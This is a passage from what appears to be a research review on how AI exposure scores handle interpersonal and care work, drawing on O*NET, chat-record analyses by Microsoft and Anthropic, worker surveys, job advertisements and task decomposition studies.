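Bouquet and Sheffi checked the assumption by making every non-routine task last longer than every routine one. The original shares explained 86% of the variation in the new shares when non-routine tasks lasted twice as long, and 56% when they lasted five times as long. That is reassuring for the economy as a whole, but the check lengthens all non-routine tasks equally, so it doesn't account for differences in length among them, such as between giving a bath and offering a reassuring word. Bouquet and Sheffi suggest calibrating the durations with time-use surveys, which would help if the surveys describe tasks in enough detail.

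### Tasks that happen together

Time shares that add up to 100% also imply that people do one thing at a time. An aide washing a client's back is often also checking the skin for sores and asking how the client slept. Suppose the bath takes half an hour and a researcher splits it equally between washing and observing. Washing has an exposure of 0, and observing has an exposure of 1 because a camera and a model could do it. The bath then scores 0.5, which implies that AI could free 15 minutes, but it would free none because the aide still has to be there for the washing.

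The same thing would happen in reverse if a machine could wash the client safely. Someone might still have to visit to see how the client was, and that would take time, whereas the worker used to do it while washing them. If exposure means time saved, scoring joint tasks separately therefore tends to overstate such a job's exposure. Changing the weights can't fix this, because there is no correct way to divide the half hour between washing and observing.

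Tasks that follow one another also depend on each other. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, do it with AI and check the result, or leave it to AI as part of a chain. In a chain, AI passes its output from one step to the next and a person checks only the final result. A data scientist might have AI fetch the data, analyse them and draft a report, and then read only the report.

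Checking a chain of AI steps takes about the same effort however long the chain is, so adding a neighbouring step takes little extra effort and mainly raises the chance of an error. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person would do better, because handing that step to a person would interrupt the chain. A job's exposure then depends on where its exposed steps fall as well as on how many there are.

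Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with teaching. A lecturer does research and prepares slides and examples in one block, which AI could do in a single run. A tutor does similar work between questions, while diagnosing what the student has misunderstood and responding at once. AI is less useful for the tutor's preparation, even if both jobs have the same exposure on a task list.

To test the idea, they combined the human exposure labels from the Eloundou study with records of which tasks people used Claude for, and had GPT-5-mini order each occupation's tasks. They measured how scattered the exposed tasks were by merging adjacent exposed tasks into one and dividing the number of tasks left by the original number. Merging two adjacent exposed tasks in a list of five leaves four, which gives 0.8, while a list with no adjacent exposed tasks stays at 1.

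Among 872 occupations, at the same overall exposure, a value 0.1 higher was associated with an AI-performed share of tasks 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points lower. This result holds when tasks that need extra software can form chains. With only the directly exposed tasks, which are few, there was no clear relationship. Similar tasks in different occupations were also about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task next to them did, after controlling for the type of occupation or activity.

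These results come from all kinds of work, and the order of the tasks is a language model's guess. Orders from different prompts agreed moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.6. The method fits care work worse than most work because talking to a client can happen at different points in a visit. Still, if tutoring is a fair guide, workers in interpersonal jobs with scattered exposed tasks will get less use out of AI than the jobs' scores suggest.

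Chains of tasks can also make interpersonal work more likely to be automated. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to read applications and write up decisions, but a clerk telephones applicants in between to clear up anything odd. The clerk may be better at the call than AI, and a rater may have marked it as unexposed, but the office might still automate it because it is the only step that keeps AI from handling the case from start to finish. Demirer and colleagues expect something similar for tutoring, with AI having little effect on parts of the job until it can do all of it.

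### When the job itself changes

Firms can also rearrange the tasks into new jobs. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) shows in a model that estimates of AI's effect on wages can have the wrong sign if they treat each job's bundle of tasks as fixed. When AI takes over part of a job, the firm may combine the remaining activities into one broad role or split them among specialists, and that choice determines which skills the market pays for. Gans concludes that the bias has "no unconditional sign". The result concerns wages, but exposure scores also treat the bundles as fixed.

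Rearranging tasks can also shift the effect of automation from one occupation to another. In Gans's model, a firm may keep its most expert job and eliminate the less expert one that used to include the automated task. On a hospital ward, for example, software that writes notes might let nurses keep their own records and eliminate the ward clerk's job. The nurses' conversations with patients would not protect the clerk's job, which may also have involved spending half the day calming relatives at the front desk.

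For workers who stay, the job may become more interpersonal. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and has more time to understand what a client wants. In Freund's (2026) economic model, AI similarly raises the return to social skills and lowers the return to analytical skills by changing what jobs consist of. If O*NET's weights still reflect the lawyer's old mix of tasks, the score will overstate how much of the new mix AI could do.

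An average also doesn't show how exposure is spread over a job's tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that higher average exposure reduces a firm's demand for an occupation, but that losses are smaller when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can shift their effort to the others. An aide whose exposure is nearly all in record-keeping is in a better position than a worker with the same score whose exposure is spread evenly across all tasks.

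### Two tests of measurement choices

Two papers from 2026 use O*NET's work-context ratings, which cover some of what task statements omit. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, seven openly available language models rated all 18,796 tasks, once with only a description of the occupation and task, and once with added material: up to five passages from news and research, six work-context ratings for the occupation, and an instruction to split the task into parts and base the label on the most time-consuming part.

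The six ratings cover face-to-face discussions, responsibility for other workers' health and safety, automation, exactness, repetition, and letters and memos. Only the discussions rating is mainly about dealing with people. The safety rating is about other workers, so it doesn't cover an aide's responsibility for a client. None of the six measures care, conflict or discretion.

With the extra material, the average task score fell from 0.47 to 0.31, and many interpersonal occupations and tasks scored much lower in the finished index than in the 2023 one. The score for general paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05. Tasks that fell to zero include advising chiropractic patients on treatment, negotiating pay agreements with unions, and presenting cases to juries. The score for paralegals, however, rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

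This comparison doesn't prove that the old scores made interpersonal jobs look too exposed, because it doesn't isolate the effect of the work-context ratings. The models saw the ratings, the news and the instruction together, so any of the three could have lowered the scores. The comparison with 2023 also involves different models, a new rubric, new task weights, and a final adjustment towards tasks that people use Claude for. Like the old rubric, the new one has a rule that gives zero to much live interaction. The news collection covers AI in offices far better than AI in clinics, so the models had less evidence that could raise a paediatrician's score.

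Some of the zeros are probably too low. Of the 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use, the finished index rated 24% as unexposed. One of these was interviewing people and keeping track of their answers, which all seven models had marked as zero. People's use of Claude for a task doesn't show that it halves the time, as the rubric requires, but it does suggest that a zero shouldn't be read as no exposure at all. The extra material didn't clearly improve how well the scores identified the tasks people use Claude for, but it did bring scores for whole occupations somewhat closer to recorded use.

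*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) leaves the exposure scores unchanged, including those for interpersonal occupations, and compares them with 21 work-context ratings of hazards, unpleasant surroundings, repetition and lack of discretion. Across 754 occupations, higher exposure to language models went with better conditions. Nursing assistants are in the group with worse conditions and lower exposure, along with construction labourers and truck drivers.

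Most of that relationship disappeared once Yu controlled for physical demands, training and wages. The remaining relationship with language-model exposure was too small to distinguish from zero, and exposure explained only about 1% of the remaining variation in conditions when each occupation counted equally. A weaker relationship persisted for the ability-based score by Felten and colleagues. So these working conditions may add little to a language-model score beyond what we already know about physical work. The ratings also omit emotional demands and relations with other people, which matter most for care.

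Within broad occupational families, workers tended to have more freedom to make decisions in jobs with higher exposure to language models, while the link between exposure and repetition was weaker and could be zero. A score that treated discretion as protection from AI would therefore tend to lower exposure estimates most for jobs that now rank as highly exposed. It would lower them less for jobs like the aide's, in which workers make decisions constantly but have limited official freedom.

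### What gives each sign

The conditions and the evidence for them are as follows:

| Condition | The job looks | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The missing work is harder for AI than the listed work | Too exposed | TaskNet measured the gap in six occupations, but accounts of it don't say how much of the missing work is interpersonal |
| The missing work is easier for AI | Too safe | The same |
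| Raters credit the words in an interaction and overlook the rest | Too exposed | Newer ratings moved many such tasks to zero, but under a rubric that favours that result |
| Raters give zero to interactions that AI could speed up | Too safe | People use Claude for some tasks rated zero, but the time saved is unknown |
| Brief, frequent paperwork outweighs long contact | Too exposed | O*NET has no data on duration |
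| Exposed tasks overlap with work that needs a person | Too exposed | Indirect: occupations with scattered exposed tasks use AI less |
| An interaction interrupts a chain of AI steps | Too safe | Indirect: tasks next to AI-performed tasks are more likely to involve AI |

For hands-on care jobs, errors in the task list and ratings are more likely to understate AI exposure than overstate it, because the scores are already low and can't be much too high. The error is probably modest, since someone still has to do the washing and lifting. Weighting could instead overstate exposure if it counts an aide's note-taking as a larger share of working time than it is. Scores for jobs that consist mostly of talk, such as selling, counselling and casework, have more room for error in both directions, and the evidence doesn't show which direction is more likely.

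None of these studies measures the exposure of the missing interpersonal work or the rating error on the interpersonal tasks already listed, which together would determine the direction and size of the bias. The missing work would be fairly easy to assess, because someone could sort and rate the statements that TaskNet added. Measuring the rating error would take longer, because researchers would have to test AI on the tasks with real clients who can tell whether the quality has stayed the same.

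## What records and surveys of AI use show about interpersonal tasks

Testing AI with real clients is slow, but AI companies already hold millions of conversations in which people have asked for help with work, for advice or for company. Researchers at Microsoft and Anthropic have matched such conversations to O*NET to find which occupations' tasks appear in them. The matches are evidence of what people have done with AI, whereas raters can only estimate what people might do with it. But the results depend on how a language model sorts each conversation and whether O*NET has a suitable category for it.

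### From a conversation to a score

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 100,000 US conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. A language model, GPT-4o, checked each conversation against all 332 of O*NET's intermediate work activities, and a conversation could match several or none. A smaller model judged whether Copilot had completed the user's task. For each match, GPT-4o also estimated the scope, meaning how much of that activity Copilot could handle, across all the occupations that do it, with the ability it had shown in the conversation.

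An occupation's "AI applicability score" combines these judgements:

Score = sum of (weight of activity × completion rate × share of conversations with at least moderate scope)

The weights come from O*NET's importance and relevance ratings, and the sum includes only activities that make up at least 0.05% of Copilot use. Suppose, in an invented example, that a counsellor's job is 50% advising people, 30% writing records and 20% arranging services. If Copilot completes 90% of the advice conversations and 40% of them have at least moderate scope, advice adds 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.18 to the score. If the figures for records are 90% and 50%, they add 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.135. If arranging services falls below the 0.05% cutoff, it adds nothing, and the total is about 0.32.

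An activity therefore scores zero if people rarely bring it to Copilot, even if the answers are good. Tomlinson and colleagues also show that the share of US workers with at least half their work covered could range from almost none to almost all, depending on the cut-off, so they use the scores only to compare occupations.

The matching of conversations to work activities is also uncertain. Three of the researchers labelled a sample of conversations by hand and agreed only moderately about which activities matched. Agreement between GPT-4o's labels and theirs was slightly lower than agreement among the three, and GPT-4o's estimates of scope were even less reliable.

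### What the user wants and what the AI does

Tomlinson and colleagues classify each conversation twice, once by what the user wants to do and once by what the AI does. If someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, while the AI's action is to train someone to use it. The two sets of activities did not overlap at all in 40% of conversations. The published score averages a score for user goals and a score for AI actions.

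The distinction between user goals and AI actions matters for interpersonal work because the AI often acts as a teacher or adviser. Coaching's share of AI actions was 10.6 times its share of user goals, and for teaching academic or vocational subjects the ratio was 6.6. Exercise trainers rank at the 17th percentile of occupations on user goals but at the 79th on AI actions.

A woman might ask Copilot how to bathe her frightened mother. A study might classify her goal as researching a healthcare issue and Copilot's action as training someone on a health topic. If the study recorded only her goal, it would miss that Copilot did something a visiting nurse might otherwise have done.

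Users were less satisfied when Copilot itself gave support or encouragement than when it helped them support someone else. This was one of the two largest gaps in satisfaction between Copilot doing an activity and helping a user do it. It suggests that AI may be better at helping an aide prepare to comfort a client than at comforting the client. But the ratings come only from users who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and someone in distress may be harder to please than someone writing a condolence card.

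The scores for groups of occupations separate work done mostly by talking from hands-on care:

| Occupation group | Applicability score |
|---|---|
| Sales | 0.32 |
| Community and social service | 0.25 |
| Teaching and library work | 0.23 |
| Personal care and service | 0.20 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 0.12 |
| Healthcare support, including home health aides | 0.05 |

Sales has the highest score of the 22 groups and healthcare support the lowest. Across occupations, the scores correlate at 0.73 with the Eloundou study's human ratings of direct exposure, so AI use broadly matches predicted exposure.

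Some of the high scores are doubtful, however. Passenger attendants rank third of all occupations, mainly because Copilot is good at providing information. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that they may be extrapolating too far, and that general assistance means something different for an attendant than for Copilot. The same could be true of social workers. Copilot can advise someone on how to apply for housing benefit, but a social worker may also have to work out why the client keeps missing appointments.

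### Matching conversations to tasks at Anthropic

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. Its original method matched each conversation to a single O*NET task statement, and so usually to a single occupation. Microsoft's method counts an activity toward every occupation that involves it. In January 2026, Anthropic also began weighting an occupation's tasks by how often Claude succeeds at them and how important they are to the job, which brings its measure closer to Microsoft's.

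The results are more informative about teaching than about care. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that education's share of Claude use was rising. The rise could come from teachers preparing lessons or from students, because a request to explain photosynthesis resembles a teacher's task whoever makes it. A June 2026 report that separates coursework from paid work finds that 20% of coursework conversations produce explanations and 11% produce educational materials (Anthropic, 2026). Some apparent use of AI in teaching may therefore be students getting help they might otherwise have sought from a teacher or tutor.

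The June report does not give separate shares of use for care, teaching or social service occupations. Its figures for managers show why such shares would be hard to interpret. Managers made up 23% of the Claude users who answered a linked survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of those users' sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for things other than management. Some may also have been doing management work that the classifier didn't recognise, such as rewording an email to an employee who had just missed a promotion.

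Anthropic also asked people which tasks they thought AI would never be able to do. Some respondents, especially those with at least 15 years' experience, named building trust and managing people. These opinions are informed, but the respondents as a group had little connection to care work. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics, and only 12% were women, although women do most paid care work.

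### Where a grieving client goes

Suppose an aide tells a chatbot that her client's husband died on Sunday, and asks whether to mention him when she visits tomorrow or wait for the client to do so. Microsoft's classifier could reasonably match this to providing support or encouragement to others. Anthropic's could choose the statement on emotional support from the aide's task list, or a similar one from a nurse's or counsellor's, since the message may not reveal the writer's job.

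Either choice would be sensible, but neither would record that the question was about whether to speak or wait. O*NET has no item for that decision, so a thousand similar conversations would make emotional support look more common without showing that the list was incomplete. Matching chat records to O*NET can show which of its categories people use AI for, but it can't reveal a category that O*NET lacks.

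The conversations that match no task, which Anthropic's data label "none", might be more informative. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, drop this category when they convert the data to work activities, which makes sense for their purpose. But someone looking for unlisted interpersonal work could start by reading a sample of those conversations. Bick and colleagues also note that Anthropic's task file comes from O*NET release 20.1, so any task added since then is missing from it.

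### Asking workers what they use AI for

Bick and colleagues asked workers for their occupation, so they did not have to guess it. Their survey is designed to represent US adults aged 18 to 64, and the analysis covers nearly 14,000 workers in four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026. Each worker saw up to ten of O*NET's detailed work activities, chosen as the most important for their occupation, and ticked the ones they did, 4.7 on average. Those who used generative AI at work then ticked the activities they regularly used it for.

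This gives an adoption rate for each activity:

Adoption rate = workers who use AI for the activity / workers who do the activity

By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Adoption was lowest in personal services, manual work and some healthcare jobs, including animal caretakers (5%), receptionists (8%) and licensed practical nurses (10%). Other jobs that involve frequent contact with people were near the top, such as public relations specialists and personal financial advisers, both at about 80%.

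Adoption rates for activities span a similar range. Among the activities that O*NET groups as interacting with others, adoption was highest for resolving conflicts and negotiating, and lowest for assisting and caring for others. Nobody in the sample reported using AI to take specimens from patients or to help practitioners with medical procedures. Some activities had as few as 20 responses, though, and at that sample size a rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

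To compare use with exposure, Bick and colleagues calculated the adoption rate one would expect from ζ, the Eloundou score that gives full credit for software built on a language model. These are some of the largest gaps:

| Occupation or activity | Actual adoption | Expected from ζ |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 8% | 54% |
| Medical secretaries | 17% | 61% |
| Customer service representatives | 30% | 61% |
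| Special education teachers | 71% | 39% |
| Evaluating patients' or clients' conditions or treatments | 4% | 18% |
| Helping others to get services or resources | 12% | 28% |
| Resolving personnel or operational problems | 40% | 17% |

The researchers offer several reasons for low use in clerical jobs, including confidential records, fixed procedures and limited technical skills. Another possible reason is omission error, since the task lists may leave out work such as calming people who have waited too long. The survey can't separate these explanations because workers don't report why they don't use AI for a task.

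Special education teachers do highly interpersonal work, but the researchers' summary, the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), points out that such jobs also involve planning, communication and finding information. A teacher may well use AI to adapt a worksheet for a pupil who can't sit still, and then teach the lesson without it. High AI adoption in an interpersonal job therefore doesn't mean that workers use it for the interpersonal part.

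Bick and colleagues also suggest that workers with more autonomy find more uses for AI. If so, discretion can raise AI use even in jobs where people still make the decisions. For example, a teacher can decide to try a chatbot, while a receptionist may be told not to enter patients' names into one. But the suggestion is based on the occupations with the largest gaps, and some of those gaps are probably noise, since the same list has laundry workers at 49% and construction equipment operators at 61%.

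Across all occupations, the scores predict use moderately well. These are the correlations with adoption:

| Exposure score | Occupations | Work activities |
|---|---|---|
| α (chatbot alone) | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| β (software at half weight) | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| ζ (software at full weight) | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Felten and colleagues | 0.73 | Not available |

The score by Felten and colleagues does slightly better than ζ even though it doesn't measure social skill, so a high overall correlation doesn't prove that a score handles interpersonal work correctly. As with Schaal's index, much of the correlation could come from easy contrasts between desk jobs and manual jobs.

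The scores also poorly predict whether an individual worker uses AI. Occupation explains about 18% of the variation in individual use, and ζ explains about 8%. Two social workers with the same duties can easily differ in whether they use AI, and Bick and colleagues find that experience with AI on one task makes people more likely to use it for others.

The survey is independent of the chat records but not of O*NET. An aide sees a list of only the ten most important O*NET activities. If she once asked a chatbot how to calm a client before a bath, she may find nothing on the list that fits. The question is also about regular use, and people may not notice AI that is built into other software. Bick and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound for the use of such built-in AI.

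### When everything looks like editing

The survey also allows a check on the chat records, because the workers' occupations are known. Bick and colleagues first explain why a task's share of chats is different from its adoption rate. The number of chats about a task depends on three things:

Chats = how common the task is × share of workers who use AI for it × chats per use

Suppose 1,000 workers write reports and 100 support bereaved families, and half of each group uses AI for the task. If each AI user has three chats about a report or one about a family, the chat records will contain 1,500 chats about reports and 50 about families. That is 30 times as much recorded use for reports, although the adoption rates are the same.

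The records also overcount generic activities. Editing written material accounts for 15.1% of ChatGPT use in OpenAI's data, but only 2.4% of US workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that activity. Far more people than that edit at work. In most jobs, O*NET includes the editing in a larger task, such as preparing a report, and a classifier cannot identify that task from the text alone.

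The ten largest activities account for between 46% and 61% of use in the records from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, compared with 22% in the survey. The survey's task shares correlate at only 0.11 with OpenAI's, 0.34 with Anthropic's and 0.10 with Microsoft's. Differences between the platforms' users may explain some of this, but the records also disagree with one another.

When the work is interpersonal, classification probably loses the purpose of the conversation. A social worker might ask for kinder wording in a letter that tells a mother when she can next see her son. The classifier would file this under editing, and the use would count towards editors' exposure instead of social workers'. Directing an organisation's operations, which often means directing people, has the largest share of AI use in the survey, at 4.1%, but no more than 0.2% in any of the chat records.

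Bick and colleagues conclude that occupation figures built from chat records are likely to be inaccurate. Microsoft counts each activity toward every occupation that O*NET lists it for. This solves only part of the problem, because social workers' use of AI for editing still isn't counted toward their occupation if O*NET doesn't list editing for them. Bick and colleagues don't test interpersonal conversations separately, so the size of the error for care or casework is unknown.

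### Needs that never reach a worker

Animal caretakers had the lowest adoption rate in the survey's published rankings, at 5%, yet they are at the 89th percentile of Microsoft's score for user goals. This is probably because pet owners ask Copilot about their own animals, and Microsoft's data don't separate work from leisure. The score is a very poor measure of how caretakers use AI, but it does capture people getting answers without going to a worker, which the survey of workers can't.

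The same thing can happen with people's own troubles. A widower might pay an agency for two visits a week, mostly for company, then start talking to a chatbot in the evenings and cancel one of the visits after a few months. The aide's hours would fall, even though she would truthfully report that she never uses AI and a rater might correctly judge that AI can't help her keep him company any faster. Measures that start from a worker's tasks miss this because the client, not the aide, adopted the technology.

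Personal use is common. Bick and colleagues found that 55% of US adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI outside work in May 2026, though that includes recipes and holiday plans. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that 11% of Claude conversations produce guidance, and that more than 80% of those are personal. Personal guidance therefore makes up at least about 9% of all Claude conversations, but Anthropic does not say how much of it concerns feelings or relationships.

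Anthropic also found that emotional support, medical questions and investment advice make up a larger share of conversations at weekends. These shares could rise just because other use falls, so they don't show that people turn to Claude when counsellors are unavailable. Personal conversations overall rise from about 35% of use on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. If a typical weekday had 35 personal conversations and 65 others, the personal share would reach 50% if the others fell to 35, with no increase in personal conversations.

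The figure that comes closest to measuring substitution is from Anthropic's survey, in which 27% of respondents reported savings on services they would otherwise have had to buy. This is direct evidence that AI replaces some purchases, at least among frequent Claude users, but it doesn't show which services they were. They may have been translation or web design rather than counselling or tutoring.

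Even an exact count of chatbot conversations about loneliness or grief would not measure their effect on paid work. Some people who have these conversations would otherwise have talked to a friend, and others to nobody. A chatbot may also persuade someone to see a counsellor. Suppose 1,000 people take a worry to a chatbot, and 50 of them do so instead of paying for a counselling session. If the conversation leads 80 others to book a session, demand for counselling rises by 30 sessions. If it leads only 20 others to book, demand falls by 30, though the chat records could look identical.

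Estimating the effect would require asking people who use chatbots for support what they would have done without one, and then tracking their use of paid services. Records of cancelled visits and waiting lists would also help, but a counsellor with 40 people waiting would be just as busy if ten of them settled for a chatbot.

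## Other ways to measure interpersonal work

Surveys of individual workers are also an alternative to O*NET's task lists, and can show differences between two aides that an occupational average removes. Researchers have also read job advertisements, split activities into smaller steps and watched people at work. These methods capture different amounts of care, discretion and interpersonal judgement, and the ones that capture the most are the hardest to turn into a score.

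### Surveys of individual workers

The British Skills and Employment Surveys ask people in paid work how important each of up to 44 activities is in their own job. The list includes caring for and advising people, listening carefully, persuading, handling other people's feelings and managing one's own. Roofers and aides both get the questions about feelings, so the surveys can record emotional labour even in jobs where an analyst wouldn't have thought to look for it. On a scale from 0 to 1, workers rate the importance of the items on feelings and appearance at 0.68 on average, above writing (0.60) and close to reading (0.71).

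Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*, used the answers to build the Generative AI Susceptibility Index, or GAISI. They had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, estimate the probability that AI would cut the time for each activity by at least 25%, with a separate estimate for each of 25 broad occupational groups. Exposure that depends on extra software counts for half, as it does in β. Each worker's own importance ratings then serve as the weights:

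Job's score = sum of (activity's exposure × its importance to this worker) / sum of importance ratings

The average job scores 0.40, and the middle 80% of jobs run from 0.23 to 0.51.

Two people with the same job title can now have different scores, but the difference is usually small. Older occupation-level scores, including those by Felten and colleagues and by Frey and Osborne, together explain about 82% of the variation in GAISI, so differences between workers in the same occupation can account for at most about 18%. That 18% corresponds to a typical spread of about 0.05 around an occupation's average, compared with 0.11 across all jobs.

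GAISI's design limits how far scores can differ between jobs with the same title, so similar scores don't show that the jobs themselves are nearly all alike. Suppose an aide's job scores 0.30 and her importance ratings add up to 26, about the national average. If she changed her answer on caring from "fairly important" (0.5) to "essential" (1), and that activity had no exposure, her score would fall only to 0.294. An activity also has the same exposure for everyone in a broad group, and one of those groups covers home carers, nursery nurses and kennel staff. GAISI can therefore reflect how much caring matters in each aide's job, but not differences in the caring itself, such as having clients who are frightened of water.

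Gemini rated most of the interpersonal and emotional activities as unexposed. Henseke and colleagues think the model plausibly drew on published exposure scores from its training data, so these ratings are weak independent evidence about what interpersonal work AI can do.

The 44 activities also cover only part of the work. Henseke and colleagues used the relationship between people's usual hours and their importance ratings to estimate that the activities account for about a third of working time, and 32% in caring and leisure jobs. They then tested how well the index predicted who used AI at work if AI could help with none of the remaining work, or with all of it. Assuming none predicted AI use about as well as the original index, while assuming all did barely better than chance. They take this as support for the index, but it is less reassuring for anyone interested in care, because the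 data fit about as well if AI can't help with any of the unmeasured work.

None of the 44 activities covers discretion. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, asks about it in the European Working Conditions Survey, with separate questions on whether workers can change the order of their tasks, their methods and their speed. An aide could report that she decides how to give a bath but not when. Eurofound also asks how often people deal with angry clients, patients or pupils, and whether they have to hide their feelings. But the answers still describe the whole job, and a national sample contains few people from any one occupation, so they are more useful for checking O*NET's ratings than for replacing them.

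### Where workers think a person is needed

The Stanford researchers behind *Future of Work with AI Agents* asked workers a different question: how much would a person have to stay involved if AI helped with a task? Workers answered on the Human Agency Scale:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H1 | AI handles the task entirely on its own |
| H2 | AI needs a little human input to do its best |
| H3 | A person and AI work as equal partners and do better than either alone |
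| H4 | AI needs human input to complete the task |
| H5 | AI cannot function without continuous human involvement |

The resulting database, WORKBank, has ratings from 1,500 workers on 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Fifty-two AI experts rated the same tasks. The two groups chose the same level for only 27% of tasks. For 47%, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary, and for the remaining quarter they wanted less.

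Interpersonal communication most clearly distinguished the tasks that workers rated H5. The tasks that experts rated H5 also involved a lot of it, along with specialist knowledge. The pattern is probably real, but the survey may have strengthened it, because workers had to consider several features of the task, including dealing with people, before choosing a level.

The wording is also a problem, because workers chose the amount of collaboration "needed to complete this task effectively", which *Future of Work with AI Agents* treats as the amount they want. An aide might think a machine could comfort a client well enough but still believe a person should do it, and she couldn't express both opinions on the scale.

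WORKBank also covers only tasks that people can do on a computer. Editors were the only occupation for which workers mostly chose H5, which would be surprising if the sample included tasks such as helping people bathe. When asked how they imagined using AI in their daily work, 28% of respondents expressed worry or dislike. Only about one in six of those objected to AI's lack of human qualities, while far more doubted its accuracy. Workers who provide physical care or calm clients' fears might well have answered differently.

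In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring care and discretion by asking workers what their tasks mean to them. They asked 202 US workers 33 questions about tasks they knew well, covering 171 tasks in all. One question was about recognising and responding to other people's emotions. Another was about whether the worker was free to decide how to do the task, which O*NET measures only for the job as a whole.

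Tasks less likely to be exposed to AI involved more emotional awareness, in-person contact and relationship building. The more exposed tasks involved more creativity, happiness and freedom. The finding on freedom is similar to the pattern in O*NET's ratings, and is another reason not to treat discretion as protection from AI.

Ranjit and colleagues also limited their main comparison to computer-based tasks. Before applying this limit, they had noticed that their first filter removed occupations such as nursing and teaching, and had put 427 occupations back by hand. The finding about emotional awareness therefore applies only to interpersonal work done on a computer.

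Most of the ratings in that comparison also came from GPT-4o, which played the part of a worker in each occupation and rated 10,131 tasks. Adding the model to the human raters improved their measured agreement by 0.108, but adding its ratings in random order improved it by 0.079. Nearly three quarters of the apparent gain would have come from any extra rater with a similar spread of scores. When the researchers repeated the comparison with human ratings alone, all seven main differences except the one in creativity remained.

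### What employers write

Worker surveys are slow and fairly expensive, while employers publish new job descriptions every day. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses 752.6 million advertisements from China's five leading recruitment platforms, covering January 2022 to June 2026. Language models extracted short phrases from a sample, merged those with the same meaning, and wrote search patterns to find them in the rest. The most important merging step cost about 3,300 yuan, and a full scan of the advertisements takes hours on a single workstation. The results can be updated monthly, whereas O*NET's task list for computer programmers changed little between 2015 and 2026.

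The system separates 44,479 tasks, which the new employee will do, from 20,721 requirements, which the candidate must meet. This distinction matters for interpersonal work because employers more readily ask for traits such as patience than describe the work that calls for them. In advertisements for customer service representatives, for example, the requirements stress disposition, while the tasks are mostly the operations involved in managing client relations.

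Such requirements also contain little information. In advertisements for accountants, disposition and attitude make up 22% of the requirements at the lowest wages and 14% at high wages, where employers ask for more experience and language skills. Chen and colleagues point out that anyone can claim to be careful and responsible, and an employer can't check it. An employer who advertises for a "compassionate" aide can't check that either.

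The task categories also miss some care work. Each task has a subject, such as personal care or teaching, and one of 26 kinds of action. The actions include selling, troubleshooting and settling payments, but none covers comforting or looking after someone. Calming a client would probably fall under "execution" or "monitoring and patrol".

Advertisements are much better than GAISI at picking up variation within a job title. The average exposure of advertisements for production workers rises from about 0.17 in the lowest wage band to about 0.48 at high wages, because the high-wage advertisements describe quality records and coordination more than assembly. Accountants' exposure hardly changes with pay, although bookkeeping falls from 68% of their tasks to 49%. Jobs can therefore differ a lot in content but little in exposure, so a small spread in scores is poor evidence that the work is uniform.

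Chen and colleagues also scored every item on how far it depends on human judgement, trust, relationships, accountability and emotional labour. This score was almost uncorrelated with exposure to language models (−0.11), and handling customer complaints scored high on both. A single exposure score can't represent such a task, because AI can do much of the talking but the customer may still need an apology from someone with the standing to give it. However, different language models agreed less on the human-dependence score than on any other.

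The advertisements vary in quality and coverage. The largest cities have 20% of Chinese employment but 55% of the postings, and farm work is almost absent. On one platform, the top wage band contained annual salaries entered as monthly ones. The American advertisements that Meisenbacher and colleagues coded to O*NET's categories are easier to compare with other data, but they have the same gaps as O*NET. Putka and colleagues looked for research from the past seven years on how well advertisements describe jobs and found none that clearly addressed the question. They suggest having a language model check a large number of advertisements for the features of a good job description, which would be a sensible first step and take little effort.

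The US Occupational Requirements Survey also gets its text from employers, but through interviews. Bureau of Labor Statistics field staff ask about a job's purpose and critical tasks, then record what those tasks demand. A trained interviewer can ask what "assists residents" means, which isn't possible with a job advertisement. But the survey is mainly meant to help the Social Security Administration decide disability claims, so it covers lifting and reaching in much more detail than dealing with people. The person answering is often a manager or someone in personnel, who may never have seen the aide at work.

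### Splitting activities into smaller steps

A task statement that combines washing with reassurance might be divided into separate steps. Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, used language models to split 1,961 of O*NET's 2,087 detailed activities into 15,817 small steps, or "micro-actions", about eight for each activity. Four models each drafted a sequence of steps, reviewed one another's drafts and voted. Three stronger models settled the disputed cases, and the researchers dropped the 126 activities on which the models could not agree.

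Splitting work into steps makes some of its interpersonal parts visible. In the paper's example of a plumber called to a burst pipe, reassuring an anxious customer is a separate step, alongside finding the leak and cutting out the damaged pipe. A task-based score for plumbers would probably leave out that reassurance. Steps involving personal service made up 18% of the total, the largest of the seven classes identified.

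For an aide, though, a separate step for reassurance can be misleading. The models might divide a bath into explaining the procedure, reassuring the client, testing the water, washing, drying and recording the visit. That is better than "Bathe patients", but the aide may be reassuring the client throughout the bath. The sequence also implies that washing follows reassurance, when the right decision may be to stop before washing and come back the next day. None of the steps has a duration, so a researcher who counts them gives testing the water as much weight as washing.

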